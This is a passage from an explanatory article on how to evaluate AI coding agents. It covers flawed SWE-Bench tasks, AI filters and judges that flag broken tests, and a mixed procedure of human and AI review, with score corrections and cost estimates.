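In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. Any solution that uses another name crashes the tests, even if it works correctly. Another task describes only one of three bugs that the original programmers fixed together, but the tests cover all three.

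The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because the 138 tasks were not a random sample and faulty tasks are likely to be among those a model fails. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 had serious problems that three experts had missed or accepted. Many of those problems became visible only once a model was good enough to write correct solutions that the tests rejected.

Models can also help find such problems. In its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI used an automatic filter to examine all 731 public tasks and models' attempts to solve them. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. The engineers formed their own view before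 seeing the filter's analysis, which reduced the risk that they would simply follow it.

The largest difference was over tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents and the researcher chose it for 4.1%. The filter reduced human reviews from 3,655 to 1,430, but nobody reviewed the 445 tasks it didn't flag, so the number of faults it missed is unknown.

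*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) partly avoids this gap. Two families of models rated the tests for a set of bug-fixing tasks, and the researchers ran code to check the tests that the models flagged. Two of the researchers, who could not see the models' verdicts, then examined a sample that included 30 unflagged items. One found a problem with three of them and the other with one. They also examined 15 solutions that the procedure had classed as wrong despite passing the tests. One confirmed 10 of these and the other 12. Both checks are small, but they give some idea of how often the procedure misses real problems and how often it reports false ones.

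### Dividing the work between machines and people

A mixed procedure can use each method where it works best. Scripts suit requirements with an exact answer, such as a price, a saved record or a highlight that lasts 150 milliseconds. An AI agent can check most of the others by operating the program and saving its steps and screenshots. The agent should be able to answer "unclear". *VeriCUA* (2026) tested a judge with this option on computer tasks rather than generated programs. In one test environment, the judge decided 78% of cases and was right on 89% of those. In another, it decided 82% and was right on 95% of those.

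People then take over four kinds of item:

- requirements that the AI judge marks as unclear
- requirements on which a script and the judge disagree
- essential functions, such as steering in the snake game
- a random sample of the remaining verdicts, both "met" and "not met"

The random sample makes it possible to correct the score. Suppose that the judge marks 80% of the requirements as met. In the sample, people confirm 95% of the "met" verdicts and overturn 30% of the "not met" verdicts. The corrected score is

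0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 82%.

Researchers need a separate sample for each AI system. A judge may overrate a system whose programs look polished, and a single correction for all systems would not remove that bias.

The earlier cost example had three AI systems, 180 programs and 3,600 requirements to judge. Suppose an AI judge leaves 20% of the requirements unclear, and a person checks those 720 and a tenth of the rest (288). A second rater repeats a quarter of these checks. To keep the comparison simple, the estimate leaves out extra checks of essential functions and of conflicts with scripts.

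| Task | Full manual review, hours | Mixed procedure, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write and check the requirements | 105 | 105 |
| Train the raters | 16 | 16 |
| Install and start the programs | 45 | 45 |
| Set up and test the AI judge | 0 | 20 |
| Judge the requirements | 240 | 42 |
| Settle disagreements | 48 | 3 |
| Total | 454 | 231 |

The 20 hours for setting up the judge is a guess. At $0.26 and nine minutes per program, running the judge would add only about $47 and 27 hours of computer time. A stronger agent could cost much more, and Chi and colleagues name cost as one of the biggest obstacles to using such agents. People may need more than the two minutes assumed here for each unclear requirement. At five minutes each, the total rises to about 276 hours.

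Judging time falls by more than 80%, but total time only halves, because people still have to write the requirements and get the programs running. The saving grows when researchers test more systems on the same projects, since the 105 hours of writing are needed only once.

However, the mixed procedure is less precise because its random sample contains only 96 verdicts per system. If the judge is wrong on 8% of them, the uncertainty in that error rate is about ±5.5 percentage points, or more if errors cluster in particular programs. That is precise enough to distinguish a system that meets 60% of requirements from one that meets 80%, but researchers would have to check many more verdicts by hand to distinguish 88% from 91%.
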